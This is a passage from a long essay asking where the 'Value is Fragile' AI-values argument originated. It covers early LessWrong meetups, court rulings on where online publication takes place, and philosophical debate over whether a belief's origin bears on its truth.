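Nine months later, readers met on both coasts on consecutive nights. *Bay Area Meetup 11/17 8PM Menlo Park* (2008) announced a meeting that a reader named Robin Gane-McCalla hoped would be the first in a regular series. One commenter asked for a recording on behalf of the "poor bastards living outside the U.S." The next night's meeting was in a seminar room at MIT, near Boston. *Boston-area Meetup* (2008) names the hosts as Michael Vassar, who later became SIAI's president, and two graduate students, Owain Evans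 of MIT and Dario Amodei of Princeton, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Ten weeks before "Value is Fragile", the blog evidently had committed readers at east coast universities.

Around the same time, the economist Bryan Caplan teased Hanson on Econlib about the meetings he held "at cities around the world". Hanson had just written that people should be horrified by the pleasure they take in agreeing with their friends, and Caplan wondered whether Hanson should stop holding them. Caplan was joking and named no cities, so his remark doesn't show how far Hanson had travelled. A LessWrong user, by contrast, wrote in early 2009 that the only meetings so far had been in the Bay Area, which the MIT invitation contradicts. The user's mistake suggests that the Californian meetings were the best known.

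SIAI then encouraged readers to organise in other places. The Santa Clara meeting in the summer of 2009 was held in a house with room for Hanson, Vassar, the institute's summer interns and other guests to mingle, according to *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup*. That autumn, Vassar announced in *Less Wrong / Overcoming Bias meetup groups* that he and his wife would visit Boston, Philadelphia, New Orleans and several cities in Florida. He hoped to find thriving groups there and planned to start them where none existed. A reader in New Orleans replied that the city could be intellectually isolating and that he wanted to meet others with similar interests. Other readers asked about meetings in Phoenix and, in *LW Meetup Google Calendar*, in Washington and Ottawa. Readers in Europe were making their own plans.

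In the 2011 survey, 231 respondents said they had been to a meeting, about one in five of everyone who took the survey and slightly more of those who answered the question. A year later the number was 320, or 27%, and 70.5% said they had never been to one. The meetings were spread across many cities. An announcement from April 2012, linked under *Starting a LW meet-up is easy*, lists meetings in Brussels, Chicago, Dorset, Fort Lauderdale, London, Melbourne, Pittsburgh, Shanghai, Sydney and the Twin Cities.

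### When did LessWrong become a Bay Area community?

The move to the Bay Area happened mostly after the posts on value. The AI Alignment Forum lists several organisations with many LessWrong readers or friends among their staff. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, moved from Britain in 2016 and 2017 and went back in 2019.

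By then many individuals were moving too, particularly to Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. In 2017 someone described Ward Street in Berkeley as quickly becoming the centre of the local scene and advertised a house there for $4,100 a month, to bring more members of the community together. Others warned against coming. One writer complained that energetic people made "the pilgrimage to Berkeley" and then went quiet online. Another account described newcomers competing for time with a few well-connected people and feeling lonely. The dispute over whether to move suggests that most of the community had not always lived there.

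The people who ran the website also gathered in the Bay Area. Trike Apps had hosted the original LessWrong, but a new team took over with the relaunch in 2017. One member of this team had studied at Berkeley. Another, Ruben Bloom, found LessWrong in 2012 by searching for the word "singularity", organised meetings in Melbourne and then moved to the Bay Area, as he recounts in *The LessWrong Team*. He joined the team in 2019. Some members of the later Bay Area community had therefore first read the posts elsewhere.

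Newspapers did not at first agree on where the community belonged. Rice's timeline of the community links to a July 2012 *New York Observer* article about "New York's futurist set". In a LessWrong discussion of the article, one user said that it did not match the groups in Toronto and Waterloo, in Canada. A long magazine article about libertarians in Silicon Valley later mentioned LessWrong because one of them, who was helping to write a book about start-ups, had linked to it from his website. The link shows that the site had readers in the technology business, but it also had readers in many other places.

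The best-known critical label, TESCREAL, came later still. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they called the TESCREAL bundle, a group of ideologies that runs from transhumanism to longtermism. The R stands for rationalism, the movement that grew up around LessWrong. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, presents the paper as an answer to why big technology companies are spending so much on artificial general intelligence. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and questions whether the label is informative.

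Gebru and Torres were trying to explain the AI industry of the 2020s. Their label could be right about which ideas influence Silicon Valley now even if people first wrote or read those ideas elsewhere. Ideas can become popular in a place long after publication, especially if the people who like them move there.

For 2007, the label fits some parts of the blogs better than others. Yudkowsky lived in the Bay Area, SIAI had moved there to be near its donors, and the best-known early meetings took place nearby. Hanson lived in Virginia, and nobody knows where the readers lived. Technology was important to many of them, and the largest professional group in the 2012 survey, 29% of respondents, did practical work with computers. But people write software in Melbourne and Helsinki too, so the survey result supports calling LessWrong a site for people interested in technology rather than a Californian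 one.

Readers at the time do not seem to have thought of the blog as Californian. In October 2008 the blogger nameandnature (2008), who had been reading the archives, recommended it to friends as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The blogger imagined it as a gathering place for the "avout", the scholars who live apart from ordinary society in Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem*. The blogger knew of Yudkowsky's interest in the Singularity and found it far-fetched, but did not connect it with the technology industry.

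Living near other members also became more useful. AI Alignment Forum quotes someone who thought the ideas people discussed in person were far ahead of what they published on blogs. If so, a reader outside the Bay Area would have missed a lot. Yudkowsky may have tried out his ideas on colleagues in California in 2008 too, but he published the argument about values post by post, and a reader in Moscow could see each post as soon as a reader in Palo Alto could.

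## Can an argument first published on a blog have a place of origin?

Someone who says the fragility argument comes from Oxford and someone who says it comes from Silicon Valley could both be right. The first may mean the institute whose name was on the blog, and the second the area where Yudkowsky lived. "It comes from X" can mean at least seven things, and for "Value is Fragile" the answer depends on which one is meant.

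| What "comes from" could mean | Place | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Where the author wrote it | San Francisco Bay Area | Good, from his invitations to meet readers |
| Who sponsored the blog | Oxford | Certain for the name, but FHI probably paid little or nothing |
| Who edited the blog | Virginia | Certain, though nothing suggests that Hanson changed this post |
| Which computers held the text | Unknown | TypePad, a commercial service, ran the site on an account in Hanson's name |
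| Where people developed its sources | Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Michigan, MIT, Chicago, Santa Barbara, Aberdeen and elsewhere | Good for the ideas, weaker for how they reached Yudkowsky |
| Where people discussed it | Mainly online, under the post | Poor, since most commenters gave no location |
| Where people took it up | Many countries, and later the Bay Area in particular | Fair from 2012, poor for 2009 |

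Counting rows would not settle where the argument originated, because the count depends on how finely the question is divided. Oxford and the Bay Area each appear twice. SIAI paid Yudkowsky while he wrote, so a separate row for his employer would put the Bay Area ahead, and one for the person who chose the contributors would give Virginia a second entry. The reason for preferring one row over the others depends on what the reader wants to know.

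### How courts have located online publication

Judges have had to decide where online material is published, because the place of publication can determine which country's law applies. In October 2000 *Barron's Online*, owned by the American publisher Dow Jones, carried an article about the businessman Joseph Gutnick. Gutnick said it defamed him and sued in the Australian state of Victoria, where he lived. Dow Jones replied that it had published the article in New Jersey, where it kept its servers, so New Jersey law should apply.

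In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia ruled against the publisher. In a joint judgment, four of the judges held that defamation ordinarily happens where the person's reputation is damaged. That is ordinarily where the material is available in a form people can understand, as long as the person has a reputation there. For a web page, it is where a reader downloads it. Gutnick was complaining only about his reputation in Victoria, so Victorian law applied and he could sue there.

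The court did not decide whether the article was defamatory. *A clearly inappropriate forum*, a legal article about the case, calls the dispute a preliminary skirmish that drew international attention because no final court in the common law world had yet ruled on jurisdiction over internet libel.

The judges considered a list of places much like the one in the table. Dow Jones was a Delaware company with editors in New York and servers in New Jersey, and the author may have written the article in a fourth state. The judges accepted that each of these facts connected the article with a place, but found many of them irrelevant to a law concerned with damage to reputation. They called publication a "bilateral act", since it takes a reader as well as a publisher, and concluded that one article may have as many connections with places as it has readers.

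They were also doubtful about using the server's location. A publisher may choose a country because it is cheap to operate there, or may keep servers in two countries for safety, in which case a reader cannot tell which one sent the page. They also did not think that every wrong happens where its effects are felt. In a negligence case, the place where the defendant acted usually matters more, because the case depends on how carefully the defendant behaved.

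So *Gutnick* is not a general theory of where things on the internet happen. Discussing a copyright case that had just reached the opposite result, Reed (2009) warned in *Where does publishing online take place* that people easily make the mistake of applying *Gutnick* to every field of law.

Under American law, the owner of a "United States work" must register it before suing someone for copying it, while the owner of a foreign work need not. A published work counts as a United States work if it first came out in the United States, or if it came out there and in certain other countries at the same time. Håkan Moberg, a photographer living in Sweden, first published some pictures on a German website that sold prints of them. He sued two French citizens and a Delaware company over copies on their sites. The defendants argued that a website publishes its contents everywhere at once, including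 in America, so Moberg should have registered his pictures.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware rejected this argument in *Moberg v. 33T LLC* (2009). The judge held that even if the German site had published the photographs, it had not published them simultaneously in the United States. They were therefore not United States works, so Moberg could sue without registering them. The judge did not decide whether putting a picture on a website is publication. He thought the defendants' view would "overextend and pervert" American copyright law and conflict with the Berne Convention, the treaty that frees foreign authors from formalities such as registration.

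The treaty obliges each member country to protect foreign works without formalities, but lets it impose formalities on domestic works. Ginsburg (2009), a law professor at Columbia University, pointed out that on the defendants' view, a web page would originate in all of the more than 160 member countries. It would then be foreign in none of them, and the treaty's minimum protection might never apply. She wrote that first publication "is not something to be stumbled into," and took the judge to be assuming that an author chooses where to publish first.

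In *Kernel Records Oy v. Mosley et al* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida accepted the argument that the Delaware court had rejected. Glenn Gallefoss, a Norwegian, had made a piece of computer music called "Acidjazzed Evening", which appeared in an Australian "disk magazine" in August 2002. Kernel Records later acquired the rights and sued the producer Timothy Mosley, known as Timbaland, and others for copying it. The court held that publishing the piece on an Australian website amounted to publishing it globally and simultaneously. That made it a United States work, which Kernel had to register before suing.

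The Florida judge found the policy reasons in *Moberg* sensible but saw no basis for them in the statute. He gave "simultaneous" its dictionary meaning, which fits a new web page because everyone with internet access can open it at the same time. Ginsburg (2011) criticised this decision too, because under it a Norwegian's work on an Australian site counted as American.

Fifteen months later, the Eleventh Circuit's *Kernel Records Oy v. Timothy Z. Mosley* (2012) rejected the Florida judge's reasoning but still ruled against Kernel. The appeal court held that the judge should not have granted Mosley's motion, because the evidence didn't show that the magazine had been on a public website. He had treated "online" as meaning "on a website", though someone can also email a file to people in a single country, or put it on a site with subscribers in only three. But Kernel had to prove that its work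 was foreign, and had neither done so nor registered the work in time. The appeal court expressly did not decide what effect simultaneous worldwide publication would have.

One of these rules exists to protect people's reputations where they are known, and the other to determine who must register a work before going to court. Courts can even look to different places for different questions in the same lawsuit. In *DISH Network L.L.C. v. Gaby Fraifer* (2026), a case about unauthorised streaming of Arabic television, the Eleventh Circuit used the law of the United Arab Emirates, where the programmes first came out, to decide who had originally owned them. It used American law to decide whether the defendants had infringed the copyright.

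The rule in *Gutnick* doesn't help find the origin of "Value is Fragile", because it could pick out any place where somebody read the post and an injured person was known. Copyright law would almost certainly treat the post as a United States work. If it counts as published, an author in California published it on a blog run from Virginia. If it doesn't, the statute uses the author's nationality or residence. This rules out Oxford but doesn't decide between California and Virginia, because the classification depends only on the country.

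### What place might explain

Historians and sociologists ask where an idea came from for a different reason: to explain why it took the form it did and why people believed it. According to Stenhouse, in *The View from Somewhere*, Livingstone argues in *Putting Science in Its Place* that the places where scientists work have shaped the content of science as well as its setting. The book starts from the objection that where people do science should not matter, since carbon dioxide has the same composition in Amazonia as in Alaska.

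Livingstone (2005), in *Science, text and space*, makes a similar claim about reading. When Alexander von Humboldt published his essay on Mexico, French and German reviewers tended to discuss its more accurate measurements of latitude, longitude and altitude. British reviewers were more interested in what was commercially useful and in how the book fitted with their theology. Livingstone also describes how guesses about who wrote *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, an anonymous Victorian book, differed from city to city. Names often mentioned in Edinburgh rarely came up in Oxford. The guesses mattered because readers wanted to know whether the author was a gentleman or an infidel.

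Early descriptions of Overcoming Bias differed in a similar way, depending on whether the writer knew Hanson or only the welcome page, but they described the blog, not the fragility argument. Showing that place affected how people understood the argument would require comparing its readers in different cities, as historians have done for Humboldt, and nobody seems to have done this.

In *Placing the view from nowhere* (1998), Shapin argues that knowledge made in one place comes to be accepted in others partly through trust. In the 1660s, most people who knew what Robert Boyle's air pump could do had never seen it working, so they had to rely on those who had. Trust matters less for "Value is Fragile", because its main evidence is a set of imagined minds that a reader anywhere can imagine too. It still played some part, since Yudkowsky left most of the argument's steps to earlier posts.

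Historians had supposed that Boyle's moral tracts were aimed at radical religious sects such as the Ranters, though as far as anyone knows he never met a Ranter. When Shapin went to look for Boyle's house in Pall Mall, in London, he found that several of Charles II's mistresses had lived nearby, including Nell Gwyn, who gave notorious parties. Boyle may have had these neighbours in mind, and could hardly have complained about them openly, though Shapin offers this only as a plausible reading. His more general point is that people are drawn to ideas, or put off by them, through the people they know.

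The best reason to look at where Yudkowsky lived is that colleagues and opponents may shape what someone writes, but this does not clearly make the Bay Area the argument's place of origin. Much of his arguing was with Hanson and with people on mailing lists and in the comments, who were scattered across several countries. Conversations in Palo Alto may have mattered just as much, though they left fewer records.

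Thomas Gieryn, a sociologist at Indiana University, is interested in places that make people more willing to believe a claim. *Truth-Spots* (Gieryn, 2006) follows the Swedish botanist Linnaeus through three of them. Linnaeus first earned a reputation by collecting plants in Lapland. He then went to Leiden, which had the best botanical gardens in Europe and the experts hardest to convince. Back in Uppsala, he arranged a garden according to his own system and taught it to students from many places. Gieryn thinks Linnaeus could not have done anywhere else what he did at Leiden.

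Oxford's name on the welcome page may have had a similar effect on readers. But while Linnaeus had to persuade the botanists of Leiden, Yudkowsky did not need anyone at Oxford to approve his post, so readers who trusted it more because of the university were relying on a check that had not taken place.

Gieryn's examples are also physical places, including the courthouses and civil rights sites in his later book (Gieryn 2018, *Truth Spots*). People cannot go to a blog in the same way. A blog is a little more like the modern laboratories he describes, which gain trust by looking alike, because a scientist in another country can assume that the results do not depend on anything peculiar to the building. A blog post also looks much the same on every screen, so readers can easily forget that someone wrote it in a particular place.

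### Scattered colleagues and local forums

Researchers had colleagues in distant places long before the internet. In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane studied mathematicians working on finite groups and sociologists working on how farmers take up new methods. She asked them about their collaborators, their informal discussions and the people who had influenced their work. In both fields, a few very productive researchers connected many of the others across different universities. Robert Boyle had used the phrase "invisible college" in the 1640s for a circle he belonged to.

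The people around Overcoming Bias fit this description fairly well. Bostrom in Oxford, Hanson in Virginia and Yudkowsky in California read one another's work and wrote for the same blog. Assigning their ideas to one of the three places would miss these connections. However, nobody asked the blog's contributors the kinds of questions that Crane asked the researchers she studied, so we don't know how much each of them influenced the others.

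An online group can also be very local. One example is the WELL, an online forum that Stewart Brand and Larry Brilliant started in 1985 in Sausalito, just north of San Francisco. Members connected by telephone, which was cheapest for those who lived nearby, and many met at the forum's regular parties. Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford, traces the WELL's culture to a network Brand had already built around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas that was popular with the communes of the late 1960s. A description of the forum that left out the Bay Area would be misleading.

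An existing local network helped create the WELL's online forum. Anyone with an internet connection could read Overcoming Bias at no extra cost, and people mostly found the writing there and on LessWrong before they met other readers. Some later moved to be near one another, which made the community more like the WELL, but this happened mostly after the posts on value.

The comments also make the origin harder to locate. *Knowledge in Transit*, a chapter on the history of science, treats science as a form of communication, and Livingstone doubts there is a clear line between producing knowledge and receiving it. Yudkowsky gave his estimates of which values aliens would share only after a reader objected to the post. If those estimates count as part of the argument, part of it came from an exchange between people who may have been thousands of miles apart.

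### Is a printed paper any easier to place?

Unlike most blogs, journals normally print authors' addresses. But if a paper has three authors who work in Canada, Kenya and Japan, readers cannot tell from the addresses which of them had the main idea, or whether all three thought of it together at a conference in a fourth country.

People who compare countries' research output commonly credit each of the three countries behind such a paper with either a whole paper or a third of one. For 100 papers like this, the first method gives a total of 300 and the second gives 100. Either can be useful for comparing countries, as long as everyone uses the same one, but neither shows where an idea arose.

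Print can be difficult for courts too. The appeal judges in *Kernel* imagined a free pamphlet that goes to every household in Mexico and, a week later, to the rest of North America. That pamphlet is a foreign work. The same text by the same author would be a United States work if it went to Mexico and the United States first and to the rest of the continent a week later.

In *Gutnick*, the judges pointed out that newspapers, radio and television had raised the same problem long before the web. They also described how American courts had adopted a rule that a person could bring only one lawsuit over an edition of a newspaper, however many copies it sold. Later courts came to think that the edition must also have a single place of publication, and that this place largely determined which law applied. The judges thought this confused how many lawsuits to allow with which law to use.

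The Palo Alto address on Yudkowsky's chapter for Bostrom's book is easy to find, but deciding whether it shows where the argument originated takes judgment.

### Meaningless, settled by the author's surroundings, or dependent on the sense?

Statements about where people worked on an online argument can be true or false, so they are meaningful. Hanson edited the blog from Virginia, for example, and a reader who thought that Yudkowsky worked in Oxford would be mistaken. If an online argument could not have a place of origin, neither could the paper by authors in three countries or many newspaper articles. But people who deny that an online argument has a place of origin are right that, once we know who did what and where, there is no further fact about where the post really came from.

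An author's surroundings do not always settle where an argument originated. Every argument begins with someone who lives somewhere, and Yudkowsky's surroundings may well have affected what he wrote. However, he had written at length about the goals of AI before he moved to the Bay Area, so California cannot explain why he took up the subject. Bostrom and Wiener had also reached important parts of the argument in quite different surroundings.

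Yudkowsky's reading also came from many places. Livingstone quotes the literary scholar Gillian Beer, who pointed out that Darwin read at least sixteen other works in the month he read Malthus, and that books mix in a reader's head. Yudkowsky could have read his sources anywhere, so we need evidence of what his surroundings contributed and cannot assume they contributed the most.

The most defensible view is that attributing the argument to a place is meaningful once people say which sense of origin they intend. It may still not be useful, since the location of TypePad's servers is a clear sense of origin but explains nothing about the argument. It helps to ask what would have changed if the place had been different. Moving the servers would have changed nothing. Without Oxford's name, the blog might have had fewer readers, but Yudkowsky could have written the same post. Without Hanson's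 blog, he might have published on his own website or a mailing list, and the argument might have been less scattered and drawn different objections.

The Bay Area's influence is harder to judge. SIAI's support gave Yudkowsky time to write, but we don't know whether he could have found similar support in another city, or whether he would have written something different there. Any claim about where the argument originated has to address such questions. The answers are always uncertain, but some are better supported than others.

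"The argument comes from Oxford" loosely but accurately describes the blog's sponsorship if everyone in the conversation knows how the blog worked. But it will mislead anyone who takes it to mean that Oxford researchers wrote or approved the post.

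## Would its place of origin tell us whether the argument is right?

Where the fragility argument came from doesn't tell us whether it is right, though people may call it a Silicon Valley idea to criticize it or an Oxford idea to recommend it. Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Amia Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, credits the term to the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen, who used it in 1934. At about the same time, Hans Reichenbach distinguished between how someone arrives at a theory and whether they can justify it. He was writing in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin, and he seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

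Srinivasan's oldest example comes from the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like cattle. This suggests that the Greeks imagined gods in human form only because they were human themselves. The gods might still look human, but most people feel that the remark gives us some reason to doubt it.

Some facts about a belief's origin clearly bear on whether it is right. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and is a good reason to hold it.

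### Oxford, Harvard and a disputed distinction

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about beliefs that people hold because of how they grew up or where they studied. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he recalls choosing Oxford over Harvard for graduate work in 1961. Philosophers at the two universities disagreed about whether there is a real difference between analytic and synthetic truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, whose truth depends only on what its words mean, and "Ophthalmologists are rich" as an example of a synthetic one, whose truth also depends on the world.

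Peter Strawson defended the distinction at Oxford, and W. V. Quine rejected it at Harvard. Cohen read articles on both sides and decided that Quine was wrong. But he thought he would have decided the opposite if he had gone to Harvard, where students had studied Oxford's arguments just as carefully.

His general argument, slightly simplified, has three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing and not its rival if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
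2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival.
3. Many people who keep the beliefs they grew up with can see that their grounds are no better than other people's.

It follows that those beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, and he had a personal reason to hope it wasn't, since he had learned his egalitarianism in a communist home in Montreal. He did not think it threatened everything people learn from their parents, because someone who grew up believing that the earth is round can point to overwhelming evidence.

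Cohen argued that if people usually know the case for their own side in more depth, that explains how intelligent people can disagree but doesn't help any of them decide who is right, because the other side can say the same. Similarly, a reader who has worked through several hundred posts knows the case for the fragility argument in more depth than a newcomer does, but economists who expect many competing AIs may know the opposing case equally well.

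Some invented figures show how little you might learn from knowing a person's university. Suppose the two departments are the same size and 80% of the students in each adopt the local view. If the distinction is real, 80% of the Oxford students and 20% of the Harvard students are right. If it isn't, the figures are reversed. In both cases half of all the students are right, the same proportion you would expect if they had chosen by tossing a coin.

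### Was Cohen being irrational?

A reviewer in New Left Review found the charge of irrationality "rather strained", since few people would call their beliefs irrational just because a case they had not yet heard might be equally strong. This reply is reasonable for beliefs from childhood but works less well for the Oxford example, because Cohen had read Quine's side.

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply to Cohen's lecture of the same title, Martijn Boot separates what first caused a belief from what sustains it now. Cohen's education caused his belief, but his reading and reflection sustained it. Reflection can also change people's minds. Hume gave up the Presbyterianism he grew up with, and after reading Hume, Kant gave up some of what he had learned. Boot also asks why the students should be irrational if Strawson and Quine were not, given that those two could not settle the matter either.

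Boot's reply makes "irrational" look too strong, but it doesn't settle how confident Cohen should have been. Boot accepts that upbringing partly shapes how people reflect, and he thinks it irrational to hold such beliefs without any doubt.

In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan (2015) examined five ways of arguing from a belief's origin to the conclusion that we should doubt it or do not know it. Each depends on a disputed principle about knowledge. One principle is that you do not know something if you would still believe it even if it were false. But if you were a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding you false experiences, you would still believe you weren't. The principle therefore implies that you do not know that you have a body, or much else.

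She thinks another principle is more promising, that you know something only if the method you used to form the belief could not easily have given you a false one. But it is hard to say what your method was. If Cohen just believed what his department taught, he could easily have ended up with a false belief. But if he weighed the arguments well and the Harvard students weighed them badly, his method was better than theirs. Each side will describe the methods so that its own counts as reliable, and neither has a neutral way to prove the other wrong.

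The principle may also undermine itself. Srinivasan suspects that philosophers who trained at Oxford in the early twenty-first century are especially likely to accept principles of this kind. If she is right, anyone who uses one to dismiss what other people learned at university should doubt the principle too. She counts White among the philosophers who have found it hard to justify doubting some beliefs because of their origin without having to doubt nearly all beliefs.

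### When does origin count as evidence?

These objections rule out a general policy of distrusting any belief that depends on someone's background, but not distrust in particular cases. Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief only sometimes undermines it.

One of Srinivasan's examples shows how learning where a belief came from can remove a reason for holding it. Charlotte sees a book on a laboratory table and thinks it is red. Her chemistry teacher, whom she trusts, then tells her that a red lamp is shining on the table. Under that lamp the book would look red whatever its colour, so its appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red, though it may still be red.

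The origin of an argument matters in the same way if there is a specific reason to think that people would have believed it whether or not it was true. It also matters if a community drove away people with good objections, because then the lack of objections doesn't show that there are none. The effect on the odds that a claim is true is

new odds = old odds × P(the group accepts it | true) / P(the group accepts it | false)

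If a group has a 60% chance of accepting a true claim of this kind and a 20% chance of accepting a false one, the group's acceptance of a claim triples the odds that the claim is true. If the chance is 60% either way, the group's acceptance doesn't change the odds.

So this kind of discovery can at most cancel the support that came from other people's agreement. In a similar example from Srinivasan, Mary, who tells the truth exactly half the time, says that Liz is in Hawaii. If you have just seen Liz in Oxford, you don't have to treat Mary's claim as fifty-fifty. Likewise, someone who learns that a blog's readers would have accepted almost anything by Yudkowsky can still check his premises.

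We have to change the test for claims that could not have been false, such as sums and perhaps some claims about value. Srinivasan imagines someone who is bad at arithmetic and guesses that 236 + 582 is 818. That answer is right in every possible situation, but guessing could easily have produced a different one, so we shouldn't trust the guess. For claims like these, we can ask whether the same way of thinking could easily have led to the opposite belief.

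### Which premises might readers have accepted too easily?

The group to test here is the readership of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. A regular reader in Canberra had a special reason to accept the fragility argument that a Palo Alto resident who had never seen the blogs lacked. Cohen could compare two groups of students with known and opposite opinions, but nobody seems to have compared the blogs' readers with similar people who met the argument elsewhere, so applying the test here is partly guesswork.

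The premise that powerful minds maximise could have looked obvious to people who shared a background. Yudkowsky's posts relied on expected utility theory, which the economists among the blog's early contributors also used in their work. Tyler's loose sense of maximising fits any behaviour, so people could accept the premise in that sense whatever real machines were like, and their agreement is no evidence about machines. The fragility argument depends on a stricter premise, that a machine will push the world towards an extreme. The shared vocabulary made it easy for a reader to accept the loose premise and then mistakenly rely on the strict one.

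The same background may have helped. Brinkerhoff, in *Not So Irrelevant*, argues that a person's social identity can be evidence of accuracy as well as of error, and that we have to weigh one against the other. Programmers often see a machine do exactly what its instructions specify and not what anyone wanted, so they may have understood the Outcome Pump better than most people.

Readers with a background in software might also find it natural that one AI could get far ahead of all the others, since one improvement to a program can reach every copy at once. Economists are more used to firms that depend on one another, which may be why Hanson doubted that one AI could do this. But Hanson had also spent years working on artificial intelligence, so his profession cannot be the whole explanation.

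This worry applies most to the premise that a near miss loses almost all value, because that premise depends so much on readers' reactions. People who read long daily essays for pleasure probably care more than most about novelty and discovery, so they may be quicker to call a future of endless repetition worthless. Someone with other tastes could consult their own reaction in the same way and get the opposite answer, as some of Carlsmith's friends do. The reaction to a future without any conscious beings is more trustworthy, because people with very different tastes share it. Asking people who have never read the blogs would be a better test of how far the other reactions depend on taste than collecting more comments from people who have.

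The premise that people value many different things does best on this test. Ross, Frankena and Nozick all believed it long before the blogs existed, so the blogs' readership can't explain why they did. But they belonged to the same English-speaking philosophical tradition, so they were not fully independent of one another.

### Open dissent and quiet departures

The open disagreement on the blog is good evidence that nobody suppressed objections. It is weaker evidence that readers heard all the good objections, because people who find a blog unconvincing usually stop reading it.

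Suppose an argument has a flaw that each of 20 capable readers has a 20% chance of noticing. If everyone who notices it leaves a comment, the chance that nobody mentions it is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

If three-quarters of those who notice it leave without commenting, each reader has only a 5% chance of pointing it out, and the chance that nobody does is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If nobody points out a possible flaw, that is strong evidence against the flaw in the first case and weak evidence in the second. Nobody knows how many sceptical readers left Overcoming Bias without saying why, but many may have, since "Value is Fragile" came after hundreds of earlier posts. Self-selection probably increased after the split, when people who preferred Hanson could read him without visiting Yudkowsky's site.

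The dissent therefore helps us most in judging the premises that critics attacked, including those about maximising and a single winner. It helps less with assumptions the critics shared. Dai, Tyler and Hanson all seem to have thought it worth asking what superhuman machines would do with the distant future, and people who thought the question absurd had little reason to join in.

### Why some arguments get attention

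Critics of the argument can make better use of its social origin to explain why it received so much attention than to call it false. Srinivasan defends this kind of criticism in her 2019 paper, saying that we can ask what an idea does as well as whether it is true. One of her examples is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights flourished from the 1970s partly because it helped powerful states justify intervening abroad while inequality grew. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for failing to transform the world. Srinivasan replies that Moyn was explaining why talk of human rights succeeded and wasn't blaming human rights for anything.

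A critic could similarly argue that the fragility argument spread because it suited the people who heard it. It implies that a small number of technically skilled people may decide how the entire future goes, which flatters programmers and is useful to an institute that needs donations. Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL label is most plausible as a claim about why certain ideas attract money and influence.

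Such an explanation could be correct even if the argument is sound. A drug company may publicise a study because the result helps sales, and the study may still be accurate. But doctors who rely on the company's publicity will see a skewed sample of the evidence. If ten sound studies of a drug have favourable results and ten have unfavourable results, and the company publicises all the favourable ones but only two of the others, ten of the twelve studies those doctors hear about will be favourable.

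The right response is to look for the missing studies, and likewise for the missing arguments about AI. Millidge thinks the case of many AIs in balance is still underexplored, as one would expect from a community that had given most of its attention to a single dominant machine. If further work on that case showed that people could usually correct an AI's slightly wrong values in time, that would be a reason to reject Yudkowsky's conclusion, wherever the researchers lived.
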